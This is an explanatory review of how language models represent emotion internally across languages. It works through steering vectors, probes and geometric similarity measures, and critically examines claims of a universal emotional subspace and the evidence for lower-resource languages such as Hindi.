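# Emotion representations in language models across languages: what is shared and what weakens in lower-resource languages

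## Emotion inside a language model, and what "universal" can mean

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Predicting well depends partly on things the text only implies, such as the mood of a writer or character. An emotion representation is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that varies with that mood. Researchers study these representations to understand how models work and because changing them can change what a model writes.

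Most of this research uses English. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, studied texts in English, Spanish, German, Italian, French and Hindi and reported "a universal emotional subspace", which is roughly one small set of internal directions that represent emotion in all six languages. The scope of "universal" depends on what the researchers compared and in which languages. The term does not bear on whether models feel anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, stress that a model can represent emotion concepts, and act on them, without any subjective experience.

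### Categories and dimensions

One of the two main ways psychologists describe emotion is with a list of categories. Paul Ekman's six "basic" emotions are anger, surprise, disgust, enjoyment, fear and sadness, and later lists are much longer. GoEmotions, a widely used collection of 58,009 English Reddit comments, has 27 emotion categories plus neutral.

The alternative is to place every emotion on a few continuous scales. Valence is how pleasant the emotion is, arousal is how activated or intense it is, and dominance is how much control the person has. James Russell's 1980 circumplex uses only valence and arousal, and arranges emotions in a ring around neutral. More recent work often uses a V shape instead, with neutral at the point, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant states both tend to be intense.

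Most studies of language models use both categories and dimensions. Categories make labelling easy, since an annotator only has to tick "anger". Dimensions let researchers check their results against human ratings of valence and arousal, which psychologists have collected for thousands of English words independently of any model. Researchers usually gather texts by category, find how the model represents each category internally, and compare the arrangement of the categories with the human ratings.

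### From hidden states to a steering vector

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese model family, cuts "abhorrence" into "ab", "hor" and "rence". For each token the model holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, and updates it at every layer, or processing step. Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, has 32 layers. The list typically contains thousands of numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer gives a single point for a whole text.

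In a toy model whose hidden states each have two numbers, two happy texts might land at (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two sad texts at (1, 2) and (−1, 4). The average of each group, called its centroid, is (4, 2) for happy and (0, 3) for sad. Subtracting the sad centroid from the happy one gives (4, −1), the direction from sad to happy. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) builds its sentiment vectors the same way, using positive and negative words instead of happy and sad texts.

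To score a new text at (3, 2) along this direction, we multiply each coordinate by the matching coordinate of the direction and add the products, which gives 3 × 4 + 2 × (−1) = 10. The midpoint between the two centroids scores 5.5, so the new text falls on the happy side. A linear probe makes the same kind of calculation but learns its weights and cut-off from labelled examples. If it correctly sorts texts outside its training set, emotion is readable from the hidden states at that layer.

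Steering puts the direction to a different use. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model runs:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × steering vector

With α at 1, the sad centroid moves from (0, 3) to (4, 2), where the happy centroid was; with α at 0.5, it moves halfway there. The researcher then checks whether the model's output has changed. This tests whether the representation affects the output, which a probe can't do because it can pick up a regularity that plays no part in what the model does next. But steering is less precise than the arithmetic suggests. When Laurent and colleagues steered every neuron in a layer, the Qwen and Llama models they tried often produced gibberish, so they changed only the neurons that best separated positive from negative words.

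With more than two emotions, there is more than one direction to find. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, ranks directions by how much the points vary along each. The first few directions make up the emotional subspace.

### What researchers have established in English

Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they prompted the model to write short stories in which a character feels that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the hidden states from the fiftieth token of each story onward and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, so that the vectors would not pick up features of ordinary prose.

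The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26 percent of their variation and the second for 15 percent. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, position on the first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and on the second with arousal at 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none). Sofroniew and colleagues find this unsurprising. They expect that a simple word-embedding model, which gives each word a fixed point in space, might yield a similar layout. A valence axis found in two languages may therefore reflect little more than two vocabularies that both separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones.

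Their other tests are harder to explain by vocabulary alone. In one, a user reports having taken Tylenol and feeling great, and only the dose changes. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. Another test showed that, in Claude at least, the vectors affect the model's choices. The model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers summarised its choices as Elo scores, the rating system from chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

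van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tried to reproduce the geometry in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote its own set of stories, nine per emotion, and each then processed both sets. The first component correlated with human valence ratings at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma.

Those figures are very close to Claude's 0.81, but only loosely comparable with it. They are the best values from 31 layers in one model and 40 in the other, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues report a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The human ratings also came from different sources. Anthropic had not released code, so van der Ben and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description. They did no steering, so they reproduced the layout but not its influence on behaviour.

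The valence correlation changes with depth differently in the two models. In Apertus it is near zero through the first half of the network and passes 0.6 only around layer 20 or 21. In Gemma it peaks at layer 16 and drops to 0.14 one layer later. Comparing the two at a single fixed depth could easily suggest that one of them has no valence axis.

Arousal appears less consistently than valence in the layout of emotion representations. With stories written by Apertus, neither model's second component correlates with arousal above about 0.21, but with Gemma's stories both correlations exceed 0.40. The texts matter as much as the model here, which complicates cross-lingual work because the texts necessarily differ. Reichman and colleagues find something like arousal only on the fourth component of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, and interpret the second as dominance.

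*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) instead used human-written text, giving Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset and asking for the emotion. For every pair of emotions, Choi and Weber trained a classifier on the hidden states and used its accuracy as a distance, so emotions that are easier to tell apart lie further apart. On a two-dimensional map, these distances form a V, with neutral near the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the arms.

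Choi and Weber tested whether this pattern could be due to chance. They rotated and rescaled each layer's map to fit human valence and arousal ratings, then repeated the fit 2,000 times with the emotion labels shuffled. The true labels fitted significantly better in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32, and 34 of 80 in the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The maps bend slightly because they are V-shaped, but straight-line directions are still useful.

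The maps use only comments that the model classified correctly, about 19 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Mistral, and Choi and Weber left out several Qwen and Llama models because they recognised emotion too poorly. The V may therefore describe only the texts and models for which recognition works. In a language where recognition works less often, a map would have fewer such texts to draw on.

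### Four claims that "universal" can make

If the toy model also processes a second language, the claim that it represents emotion the same way in both could mean at least four things, which require different evidence.

The weakest claim is that emotion can be decoded in each language. Suppose the happy centroid in the second language is (1, 6) and the sad centroid is (0, 2). A probe trained on that language can easily separate the two groups. But the direction from sad to happy is (1, 4), which is at right angles to the English direction, (4, −1), so projecting onto the English direction gives both groups the same average score. Decoding emotion in both languages therefore doesn't show that they represent it the same way. Testing whether emotion can be decoded takes labelled texts in each language, a probe trained and tested within each, and a comparison with chance.

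A stronger claim is that the directions coincide. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. It can mislead when computed on raw centroids. If the second-language centroids are at (4, 12) and (0, 13), the step from sad to happy is exactly the English one, so the claim is true. Yet the raw happy and sad centroids in that language have a cosine of 0.95 with each other, because both lie far from the origin in much the same direction. A cosine of 0.9 between "happy" in English and "happy" in Hindi is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher has subtracted each language's overall average, or at least shows how much lower the cosine is for emotions that do not match.

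Some researchers train a probe in one language and apply it unchanged in another. If the probe works, that is good evidence that the languages share a direction, but it can fail even when they do. In the example just given, the happy centroid scores 4 along the English direction, below the English cut-off of 5.5. The probe would therefore label happy texts sad, although the direction is identical and only the cut-off needs to change.

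Next comes the claim that distances coincide: if fear is twice as far from joy as from sadness in English, the same should hold in Hindi. Directions can agree without this. Anger might point the same way from the average in both languages but lie only half as far out in one of them, and its distances to the other emotions would change while every cosine stayed at 1. Reichman and colleagues test for this with two families of measures. Their stress measure compares matching distances in two spaces:

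stress-2 = sum of (distance in space A − distance in space B)² ÷ sum of (distance in space A)²

Zero means a perfect match. Average distortion is the mean ratio of the two distances, ideally 1. A pair stretched to 1.5 and a pair shrunk to 0.5 also average 1, so the spread of the ratios matters too. Reichman and colleagues find that directions can agree closely even when distances are distorted, and they explicitly limit their claim to directions.

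These claims don't quite form a hierarchy in which each stronger claim includes the weaker ones. Rotating a whole layout, for example, changes every direction but preserves the distances. Something similar happens between layers of a single model. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of emotions in Gemma stays similar from layer to layer, by a measure that ignores rotation, but the valence axis does not keep a consistent direction.

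The most demanding claim in practice is that the same intervention has the same effect across languages. Testing it requires using the same vector at the same layers and strength, because extracting a new vector in each language shows only that each language can be steered. A good test compares the vector with a random one. It also checks that the output is still in the right language, which is why Laurent and colleagues count a success only when both the sentiment and the language are correct.

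An English emotion vector can point in the right direction for a second language and still fail because it is the wrong length. If the second language's step from sad to happy were (2, −0.5), its cosine with English would be 1, but the English vector would move a sad text twice as far as needed, well past the happy ones. An intervention may also work when the distances between emotions differ across languages, since it may need only one direction to be right. Claims of success should specify the outcome, too. Reichman and colleagues shift which emotion the model assigns to a text it is given, while Laurent and colleagues shift the sentiment of the text it writes, and one effect could transfer across languages without the other.

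### What counts as a lower-resource language

A lower-resource language here means one with little text in a model's training data, however many people speak it. Two languages can differ far more in how much text they have than in how many speakers they have. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two official languages with about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The first had 2 million Wikipedia articles, and the second had 5,500.

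They then sorted the world's languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. The top class had seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. The bottom class had 2,191 languages, 88 percent of the total, with around a billion speakers and almost no data of either kind.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of "low-resource". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) surveys 150 papers that use the term. Some define it by the amount of data, though not always the same kind of data, and others by the number of speakers, the lack of basic software or a community's economic position. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) proposes five levels, from very low to very high, instead of a two-way split, partly to track a language's progress from one level to the next.

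A study of a particular model would ideally use the share of the model's training text in each language, but developers often do not publish this figure. Choi and Weber note that the exact training mixtures for Gemma-2 and Mistral are undisclosed. Apertus, whose training data is open, is an exception. Most studies therefore use a proxy, and the proxies draw the line between high- and lower-resource languages in very different places.

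Reichman and colleagues chose languages that have good emotion datasets and that Meta officially supports for Llama 3.1. They call Hindi low-resource even though it meets both conditions. Laurent and colleagues put Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque in a middle tier and keep "low-resource" for Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese. Hindi is the weakest of a well-supported group, so finding that emotional structure holds up there gives only limited grounds for expecting the same in Hausa.

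## How closely emotional geometry matches across languages

The phrase "universal emotional subspace" comes from the abstract of a paper Reichman and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. Most of their evidence for such a subspace is geometric. They build one layout of emotions from artificial English text, then measure how well human-written text in several languages fits it.

They do this in five models: the base and instruct versions of both Llama-3.1-8B and the open research model OLMo 2, plus Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral. Base versions are trained only to predict text, and instruct versions are then trained further to follow requests.

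### Building the layout from rewritten sentences

The starting material comes from an earlier paper by the same authors, *Reading with Intent* (2025), which used language models to rewrite neutral passages in eleven emotions. If a passage reports that a train arrived forty minutes late, the furious and gloomy versions both describe that delay, so any difference between the model's hidden states for the two should come mostly from emotion.

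The method does not control how strong each emotion is, which *Reading with Intent* lists as a limitation. Uneven strength affects distances more than directions. For example, if the angry versions are furious and the sad ones only wistful, anger may lie further from neutral than sadness simply because the writing is more intense.

Reichman and colleagues turn each text into a single point by averaging its hidden states at a given layer, a step called mean-pooling. They then centre the data, which means subtracting the average over all the texts, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X. Singular value decomposition splits that matrix into three:

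X = U S Vᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are perpendicular directions in hidden-state space. S holds one number per direction, which measures how much the texts vary along it, and U gives each text's relative position along the directions. If the data are centred, these are the same directions that principal component analysis finds. Reichman and colleagues apply the procedure separately to the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. For some comparisons they keep only the leading 50 directions.

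Nothing in this calculation is specific to emotion. Reichman and colleagues reason that the leading directions should capture emotion because it is the main systematic difference among the inputs. That is plausible, but centring subtracts the same average from every text, so passages about trains and tax law still differ in topic. Subtracting the average of each passage's own rewrites would remove most of the topic and leave the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by removing the main directions of variation in neutral text.

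The positions of the emotions along these directions are better evidence that the directions are emotional. In Llama-Base, happy, surprise and excitement lie at one end of the first axis and anger and fear at the other, which looks like valence. On the second axis, fear and sadness lie opposite happy and surprise, which Reichman and colleagues interpret as lacking control versus having it. They tentatively label the fourth axis arousal because surprise and fear rank high on it, while happy and neutral are at the calmer end.

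They assigned these labels by inspection and described the resemblance to psychological scales as "surface-level". Happy and surprise lie opposite fear on both axes, so the distinction between the "pleasant" axis and the "in control" axis depends on where a few other emotions fall. Sofroniew and colleagues had a firmer basis for their labels because they correlated the emotions' positions with human ratings.

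The order of the emotions along each axis is fairly stable from layer to layer. Reichman and colleagues measure this with Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. The correlations on the first three axes average 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80 for Llama-Base, and 0.76, 0.70 and 0.69 for OLMo-Base, the least stable model. They rightly allow an axis to flip between layers, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. With flips allowed, random rankings of nine emotions would average roughly 0.28 instead of zero, so the observed values are far above chance.

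The order is also similar from model to model, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 with Llama-Base. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) also found a common arrangement in five small models. The paper suggests that the training objective might produce this arrangement whatever the architecture, or that the arrangement might reflect how human language, mainly English in these training sets, expresses emotion. These explanations predict different results for models of other languages, but the study's data cannot test them. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence about agreement between languages.

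### Scoring the fit of human-written text

Reichman and colleagues then turn to human-written text labelled by annotators. The English texts are Reddit comments (GoEmotions), two sets of tweets (CARER and the English half of EmoEvent) and news headlines (SemEval-2007). The Spanish texts are tweets from the other half of EmoEvent. The remaining sets are German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Italian YouTube and Facebook comments, French journalism and encyclopedia entries for children, and Hindi short stories.

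The abstract describes eight datasets in five languages, but the datasets cover six languages. The count of five may leave out English. The tables have nine rows because the two halves of EmoEvent have separate rows.

Each row compares one of these datasets with the English rewrites. Reichman and colleagues use several measures, and each can miss something that another detects.

**Centroid cosine** measures whether matching emotions lie in the same direction. For each emotion, they compare the centroid of the human-written texts, a, with the centroid of the rewrites, b:

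cosine(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The reported figure is an average over emotions, datasets and layers. Every comparison is with the English rewrites, so the figure gives little information about how closely two other languages, such as Spanish and Hindi, match each other. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same English direction are each about 26 degrees away from it. If they are on opposite sides of it, they are about 52 degrees apart and their cosine with each other is only 0.62.

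**The least-squares map** is the linear transformation that brings one set of points as close as possible to another. It consists of a matrix W and an offset k that minimise

sum of |W xᵢ + k − yᵢ|²

where each xᵢ is a point from the human-written data and yᵢ is its counterpart in the synthetic data. What remains after the best fit is the error. A linear map has a great deal of freedom. In 50 dimensions W has 2,500 adjustable numbers, enough to carry nine points in general position exactly onto any nine others. A low error is therefore convincing only if the researcher tests the map on emotions or texts left out of the fit. The mean squared errors in the paper run from 0.91 for Llama-Instruct to 1.87 for OLMo-Base, but without the typical size of a hidden state it is hard to tell whether these are small.

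**Stress and distortion** compare the distances between emotions in two spaces. In the stress-2 formula given earlier, space A is now the synthetic space and space B is the human-written one. Average distortion is the mean ratio of each distance in B to the matching distance in A, so a value below 1 means that emotions lie closer together, on average, in the human-written text.

The paper also reports stress-1, the square root of stress-2, and σ-distortion, the variance of the ratios divided by the square of their average. Llama-Base averages a stress-2 of 0.17, which corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 41 percent of a typical distance. Every dataset in the paper averages a stress-1 of at least 0.33, while the traditional rule of thumb is that values below 0.2 are acceptable. However, Joseph Kruskal devised that rule in 1964 for maps with few dimensions, and Reichman and colleagues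 point out that there is no accepted threshold for spaces with this many dimensions.

**Probe accuracy** is the share of texts whose emotion a linear probe gets right:

probe accuracy = correctly labelled texts ÷ all texts

The results section describes probes trained on hidden states after projection into the synthetic subspace. The conclusion makes the stronger claim that probes trained in one domain generalise to others. A probe trained and tested on Hindi stories shows that the subspace retains emotional information in Hindi. To show that the same boundary between emotions works across domains, a probe would have to be trained in another domain and then tested on the Hindi stories.

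A small example with three emotions and two languages shows how these measures can disagree. In each language, the emotion centroids average to (0, 0), so they are already centred.

| | English | Second language | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 1.00 |
| Sadness | (−3, 4) | (−3, 1) | 0.82 |
| Fear | (−3, −4) | (−3, −1) | 0.82 |

Although the average cosine is high (0.88), the model separates sadness from fear much less in the second language than in English. The two emotions are 8 apart in English but only 2 apart in the second language. Joy is about as far from both of them in each language (9.8 in English and 9.1 in the second), so the model separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions almost equally well in both.

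The least-squares map does not detect this change, because stretching the vertical axis by a factor of four makes the two layouts identical and leaves no error. A probe might not detect it either if the sad and fearful texts form tight enough clusters. Stress-2 is only 0.14, since two of the three distances hardly change. The average distortion of 0.70 is a clearer sign of the change, but it would also be 0.70 if every distance had shrunk by 30 percent and the layout had kept its shape. Only the individual ratios, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.25, show that one distance shrank far more than the other two.

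### Directions agree better than distances

The average cosines for Llama, OLMo and Ministral all lie between 0.83 and 0.94, for both English and non-English datasets. By this measure, text in other languages fits the synthetic layout about as well as human-written English does. The table below lists each model's overall cosine, stress-2 and probe accuracy, with simple averages over the four English and five non-English datasets.

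| Model | Cosine, all datasets | Stress-2, English | Stress-2, other languages | Probe accuracy, English | Probe accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Base | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-Base | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Ministral | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

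The differences between models are larger than most of the differences between English and the other languages. OLMo-Base has more than three times the stress of Llama-Base in both columns, although its cosine is slightly higher. OLMo-Instruct is the only model with a sizeable gap between the language groups.

Llama-Instruct has a higher cosine than Llama-Base, but its distances match less well. Of the five models, Llama-Base ranks last by cosine and first by stress.

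OLMo's instruct model scores better than its base model on both measures. In the tables, the instruct model's average stress-2 is 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the base model, although the paper's text describes the base model's stress as lower.

The distortion figures need more care, because the tables do not always give an average. If a dataset produces very high distortion, they give the percentage of affected layers instead and leave that dataset out of the model's overall average. Ministral's average distortion of 1.16, which looks close to the ideal of 1, comes from only five of the nine datasets. The other four, including Hindi, are the ones with the serious problems. (The prose says there are five such datasets for Ministral, but the tables mark four.)

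The Hindi stories are the paper's only test of what it calls a lower-resource language. Here they are beside the English Reddit comments:

| Model | Stress-2, Hindi | Stress-2, Reddit | Distortion, Hindi | Distortion, Reddit | Probe, Hindi | Probe, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.86 | high in 43% of layers | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.02 | high in 71% of layers | 0.55 | 0.42 |
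| OLMo-Base | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| OLMo-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.34 | high in 78% of layers | high in 63% of layers | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Ministral | 0.19 | 0.23 | high in 75% of layers | high in 68% of layers | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The evidence that emotional geometry breaks down in Hindi is mixed. Hindi has the highest figure of any dataset in both Ministral (75 percent) and OLMo-Instruct (78 percent), but in Ministral the English Reddit comments reach 68 percent and CARER's English tweets reach 70. In Llama-Instruct, the Reddit comments reach 71 percent, while Hindi's average distortion is 1.02, close to the ideal of 1. In OLMo-Base, Hindi's average of 1.26 is closer to 1 than that of any other dataset, including the English ones.

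Ministral has high distortion in most layers for Hindi but a stress-2 of only 0.19. This could be because large distances dominate stress, while very small ones can dominate distortion. For example, among three emotions, two pairs might be 10 apart in both languages, while the third pair is 0.1 apart in English and 3 apart in the other language. Stress-2 would be 0.04, an excellent score, but the ratio for the third pair would be 30 and the average distortion nearly 11.

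High distortion may come from a few emotions that almost coincide in one of the two spaces, while the broad layout stays intact. The extreme values in the tables, such as the average distortion of 882 for OLMo-Instruct in the 50-dimensional subspace, seem to come from these near-zero distances.

Reichman and colleagues overstate the results when they describe OLMo-Instruct's emotional spaces as "mutually unintelligible" from one dataset to another. In six of the nine datasets, fewer than half of the model's layers have high distortion, and on average its probes do at least as well as those of the other models.

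They state the main result more carefully, claiming shared directions but not an isometry (a match that preserves every distance). "Universal" therefore does not imply that a model distinguishes fear from sadness as sharply in Hindi as in English, or that a shift of a given size means the same thing in both.

### Language or genre

Each non-English language has one dataset, and nearly every dataset is a different kind of writing. The German dataset contains old plays, and the Hindi dataset contains short stories. If Hindi scores worse than English, the cause could be the language, the genre, the annotators or how well the dataset's labels match the synthetic ones.

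The genres differ greatly in sentence length and reading difficulty. The synthetic rewrites average 25.6 words per sentence, compared with 8.8 in the Reddit comments, 6.3 in the headlines and 8.5 in the German plays. On the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which expresses reading difficulty as an American school grade, the rewrites score 13 and the Reddit comments 4.5. The reference layout therefore comes from longer and more difficult sentences than most of the text it is supposed to match. Reichman and colleagues didn't calculate these statistics for the Hindi stories because the software for Hindi is limited, so the effect of genre is hardest to judge in Hindi, where it matters most.

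Genre clearly has an effect within English. In Llama-Instruct, the tweets and Reddit comments have stress-2 scores of 0.17 or 0.18, but the headlines score 0.36, higher than any of the five non-English datasets. The headlines' average distortion is 0.52, so emotions are only about half as far apart in the headlines as in the rewrites. In Ministral, however, the headlines' stress-2 score of 0.19 is among the lowest, so the effect also depends on the model.

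The German plays also suggest that the amount of training text isn't what matters most. Although German is a well-resourced language, it has higher (worse) stress-2 than Hindi in all five models, by a wide margin in OLMo-Base (0.93 against 0.44) but by only 0.01 in Llama-Base. An obvious possible cause is that the German text is two-hundred-year-old stage dialogue, although these data can't rule out something about German itself.

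EmoEvent provides the only comparison where the language changes but the genre stays the same, because its English and Spanish halves are both tweets from the same project. From English to Spanish, Stress-2 rises from 0.15 to 0.17 for Llama-Base, from 0.17 to 0.19 for Llama-Instruct and from 0.36 to 0.37 for OLMo-Base, and it stays at 0.30 for OLMo-Instruct. It rises more for Ministral, from 0.18 to 0.25.

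In Llama-Instruct and both OLMo models, stress-2 differs less between English and Spanish tweets than between English tweets and English headlines. In OLMo-Base, for example, it is 0.36 for English tweets and 0.78 for English headlines. Both differences are tiny in Llama-Base, while in Ministral the difference between languages is larger than the difference between genres. English and Spanish tweets score similarly in most models, which is the paper's best evidence that the distances carry over between languages. But this evidence covers only one pair of languages, and Spanish is in Joshi and colleagues' top class for available data.

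In four of the five models, the EmoEvent probes seem to do no better than guessing, although Reichman and colleagues describe their probes as above chance. Accuracy in those four models is 0.11 in both English and Spanish, with a spread of only 0.01, compared with 0.55 in English and 0.50 in Spanish for Llama-Base. Reichman and colleagues steer towards nine emotions, and if the probes use the same nine, guessing would give an accuracy of one in nine, or 0.11.

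Four models with different training are unlikely to fail identically, to two decimal places, in two well-supported languages. A mistake in matching EmoEvent's labels to the probe's seems more likely. Either way, the study's only matched pair provides no usable evidence on decoding for those models.

EmoEvent also lowers the averages. Without it, the same four models average between 0.48 and 0.58 on the remaining English datasets and between 0.53 and 0.54 on the other languages. Hindi scores 0.55 in Llama-Instruct and 0.45 in Ministral. Emotion therefore seems about as easy to read out in the other languages as in English, but the scores also depend on how evenly the labels are spread in each dataset. If half the texts in a dataset are neutral, a probe can score 0.50 by answering "neutral" every time.

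The Reddit row for Llama-Base may also be unreliable. Each published spread is identical to its average (0.33 ± 0.33 for stress-1, 0.13 ± 0.13 for stress-2 and 0.52 ± 0.52 for the probe), which suggests a copying error.

A better design would separate the two influences by collecting the same genres in every language or translating one labelled set of texts into all of them. A translator can weaken or strengthen an emotion, but translation would keep the subject matter and text type fixed.

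### What unrelated text would score

Any measure of similarity needs a comparison with material that should not match. Reichman and colleagues use GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems in English. These problems have little emotional content, so their geometry should match the emotional geometry poorly.

On distortion it does. GSM8K scores 29.06, while the emotion datasets that have a reported average in the full space are between 0.52 and 1.80. That is good evidence that the emotion datasets share some structure that arithmetic text lacks, at least in the layers and datasets without high distortion. (If near-zero distances produce large values so easily, some of the 29 may come from just a few pairs.)

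GSM8K, the arithmetic control, has a stress-2 score of 0.284, which is not far from the scores of the emotional texts and better than many of them. If that figure is a fair baseline for all five models, 20 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset score worse than the control. These include every dataset in OLMo-Base, all but one in OLMo-Instruct, and the English headlines and German plays in Llama-Instruct. Llama-Base is the only model that beats the control on every dataset. Scores worse than the control are only slightly more common outside English, at 12 of 25 combinations compared with 8 of 20 in English.

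A calculation with three distances shows why stress separates the two so poorly. Suppose three pairs of emotions are 3, 4 and 5 apart in English, and 5, 4 and 3 apart in another language. The order is completely reversed, but stress-2 is 8 ÷ 50, or 0.16, which is slightly better than Llama-Base's real average. The average distortion, 1.09, also looks good. When all the distances are roughly similar, as they tend to be in spaces with thousands of dimensions, almost any two layouts look alike on these measures.

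GSM8K also differs from the emotion datasets in subject matter, wording and sentence structure, so comparing them cannot isolate emotion. A more direct control would be to shuffle the emotion labels on the Hindi stories and recalculate every score. The language and genre would stay the same, so any score that barely changed could not have come from emotion. Choi and Weber used shuffled labels this way to check their maps of English text against human ratings.

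The paper reports no control for cosine, the measure behind its main claim. It gives no cosine for GSM8K or for mismatched emotions, such as anger in Hindi with joy in the English rewrites. It also doesn't state whether each dataset's average was subtracted from its centroids. If it wasn't, mismatched emotions might score nearly as high as matching ones, as the raw centroids did in the earlier toy example.

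The missing detail could also make the result more impressive. If the average of the synthetic rewrites was subtracted from everything, each Hindi centroid would still contain whatever distinguishes Hindi stories from artificial English prose, which would tend to lower its cosine with the matching English centroid. A cosine of 0.9 would then be unlikely to arise by chance. Either a table of cosines between mismatched centroids or a recalculation with every dataset centred on its own average would settle the question.

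The robotics study *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a cosine baseline. The researchers wanted a robot's face to change expression as a language model produced each word. They built axes for valence, arousal and dominance from the model's unembedding matrix, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and converts the final hidden state into scores for the next token. For each axis, they took 50 English words from each extreme of a lexicon of human ratings, averaged each group's lists of numbers, and subtracted one average from the other.

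Liu and colleagues then collected words for fear, comfort, dominance, strength and calm in English, Chinese and three other languages and placed them on the emotion axes. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, words with the same meaning had an average cosine similarity of 0.913 with one another, compared with 0.410 on random axes. In Llama-3.2-3B, the averages were 0.963 and 0.365. Axes built from Chinese words worked about as well, with averages of 0.898 in Qwen and 0.965 in Llama.

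The gap between 0.913 on the emotion axes and an average cosine of around 0.4 on random axes suggests that the emotion axes capture something these languages share. Because the random baseline is well above zero, only part of the 0.913 is due to the emotion axes.

These numbers can't be applied to Reichman and colleagues' results, which concern whole texts in a much larger space. Cosines on three axes can easily be high, and a comparison with random axes doesn't rule out that words for different emotions, such as fear and calm, might also lie close together. Liu and colleagues also required every word to be a single token. Tokenizers usually split words from lower-resource languages into several pieces, so this kind of test is hardest to run in those languages, where the answer is least certain.

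## Whether the same features and neurons carry emotion in different languages

Two languages can share a direction in hidden-state space without sharing the parts that produce it, because the direction is the sum of many small contributions. In most current language models, each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the incoming hidden state, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the hidden state.

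Suppose happy English texts activate one neuron with the vector (4, 0) and another with the vector (0, −1), both at strength 1. Together they shift the hidden state by (4, −1), the direction from sad to happy in the earlier toy model. Happy texts in a second language might activate two different neurons, with the vectors (3, 1) and (1, −2), and produce the same shift. The languages would then share the direction but no neurons. If the second language instead activated the same two neurons as English, but at strengths 1 and 4, the shift would be (4, −4), which is 31 degrees away from the English one, so the languages would share neurons but not the direction.

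Single neurons are also hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of learned directions, called features:

hidden state ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_L f_L

Each f is a feature and each z is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given text. The dictionary has many more features than the hidden state has numbers, so it can contain one feature for happy English words and another, pointing almost the same way, for happy Chinese words. Here too, counting the features that two languages share can miss a direction they have in common.

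### Emotion features in English and Chinese

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features in two instruct models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They collected candidate words for 26 emotions from a word-association project, in which people see a cue word and give the first three words it brings to mind. The candidates for "joy" were all the responses to "joy" and all the cues that had prompted the response "joy". This gave about 290 candidates per emotion in English and 241 in Chinese.

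They ran each candidate through the model and the autoencoder, then kept up to ten words whose features most resembled those of the emotion label itself. For "joy", these include "joyful" and "joyous". Every feature active on at least one of the ten words went into that emotion's set, and the 26 sets together formed the language's emotion space. The main Gemma analysis used layer 9 and a dictionary of 16,384 features:

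| | English | Chinese | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average set for one emotion | 1,277 | 1,353 | 485 |
| All 26 sets merged | 8,249 | 7,947 | 5,662 |

About 69 percent of the English features are also in the Chinese space. Chance could account for much of this overlap, because each space takes up about half of the dictionary, and two random sets of that size would share about 4,000 features.

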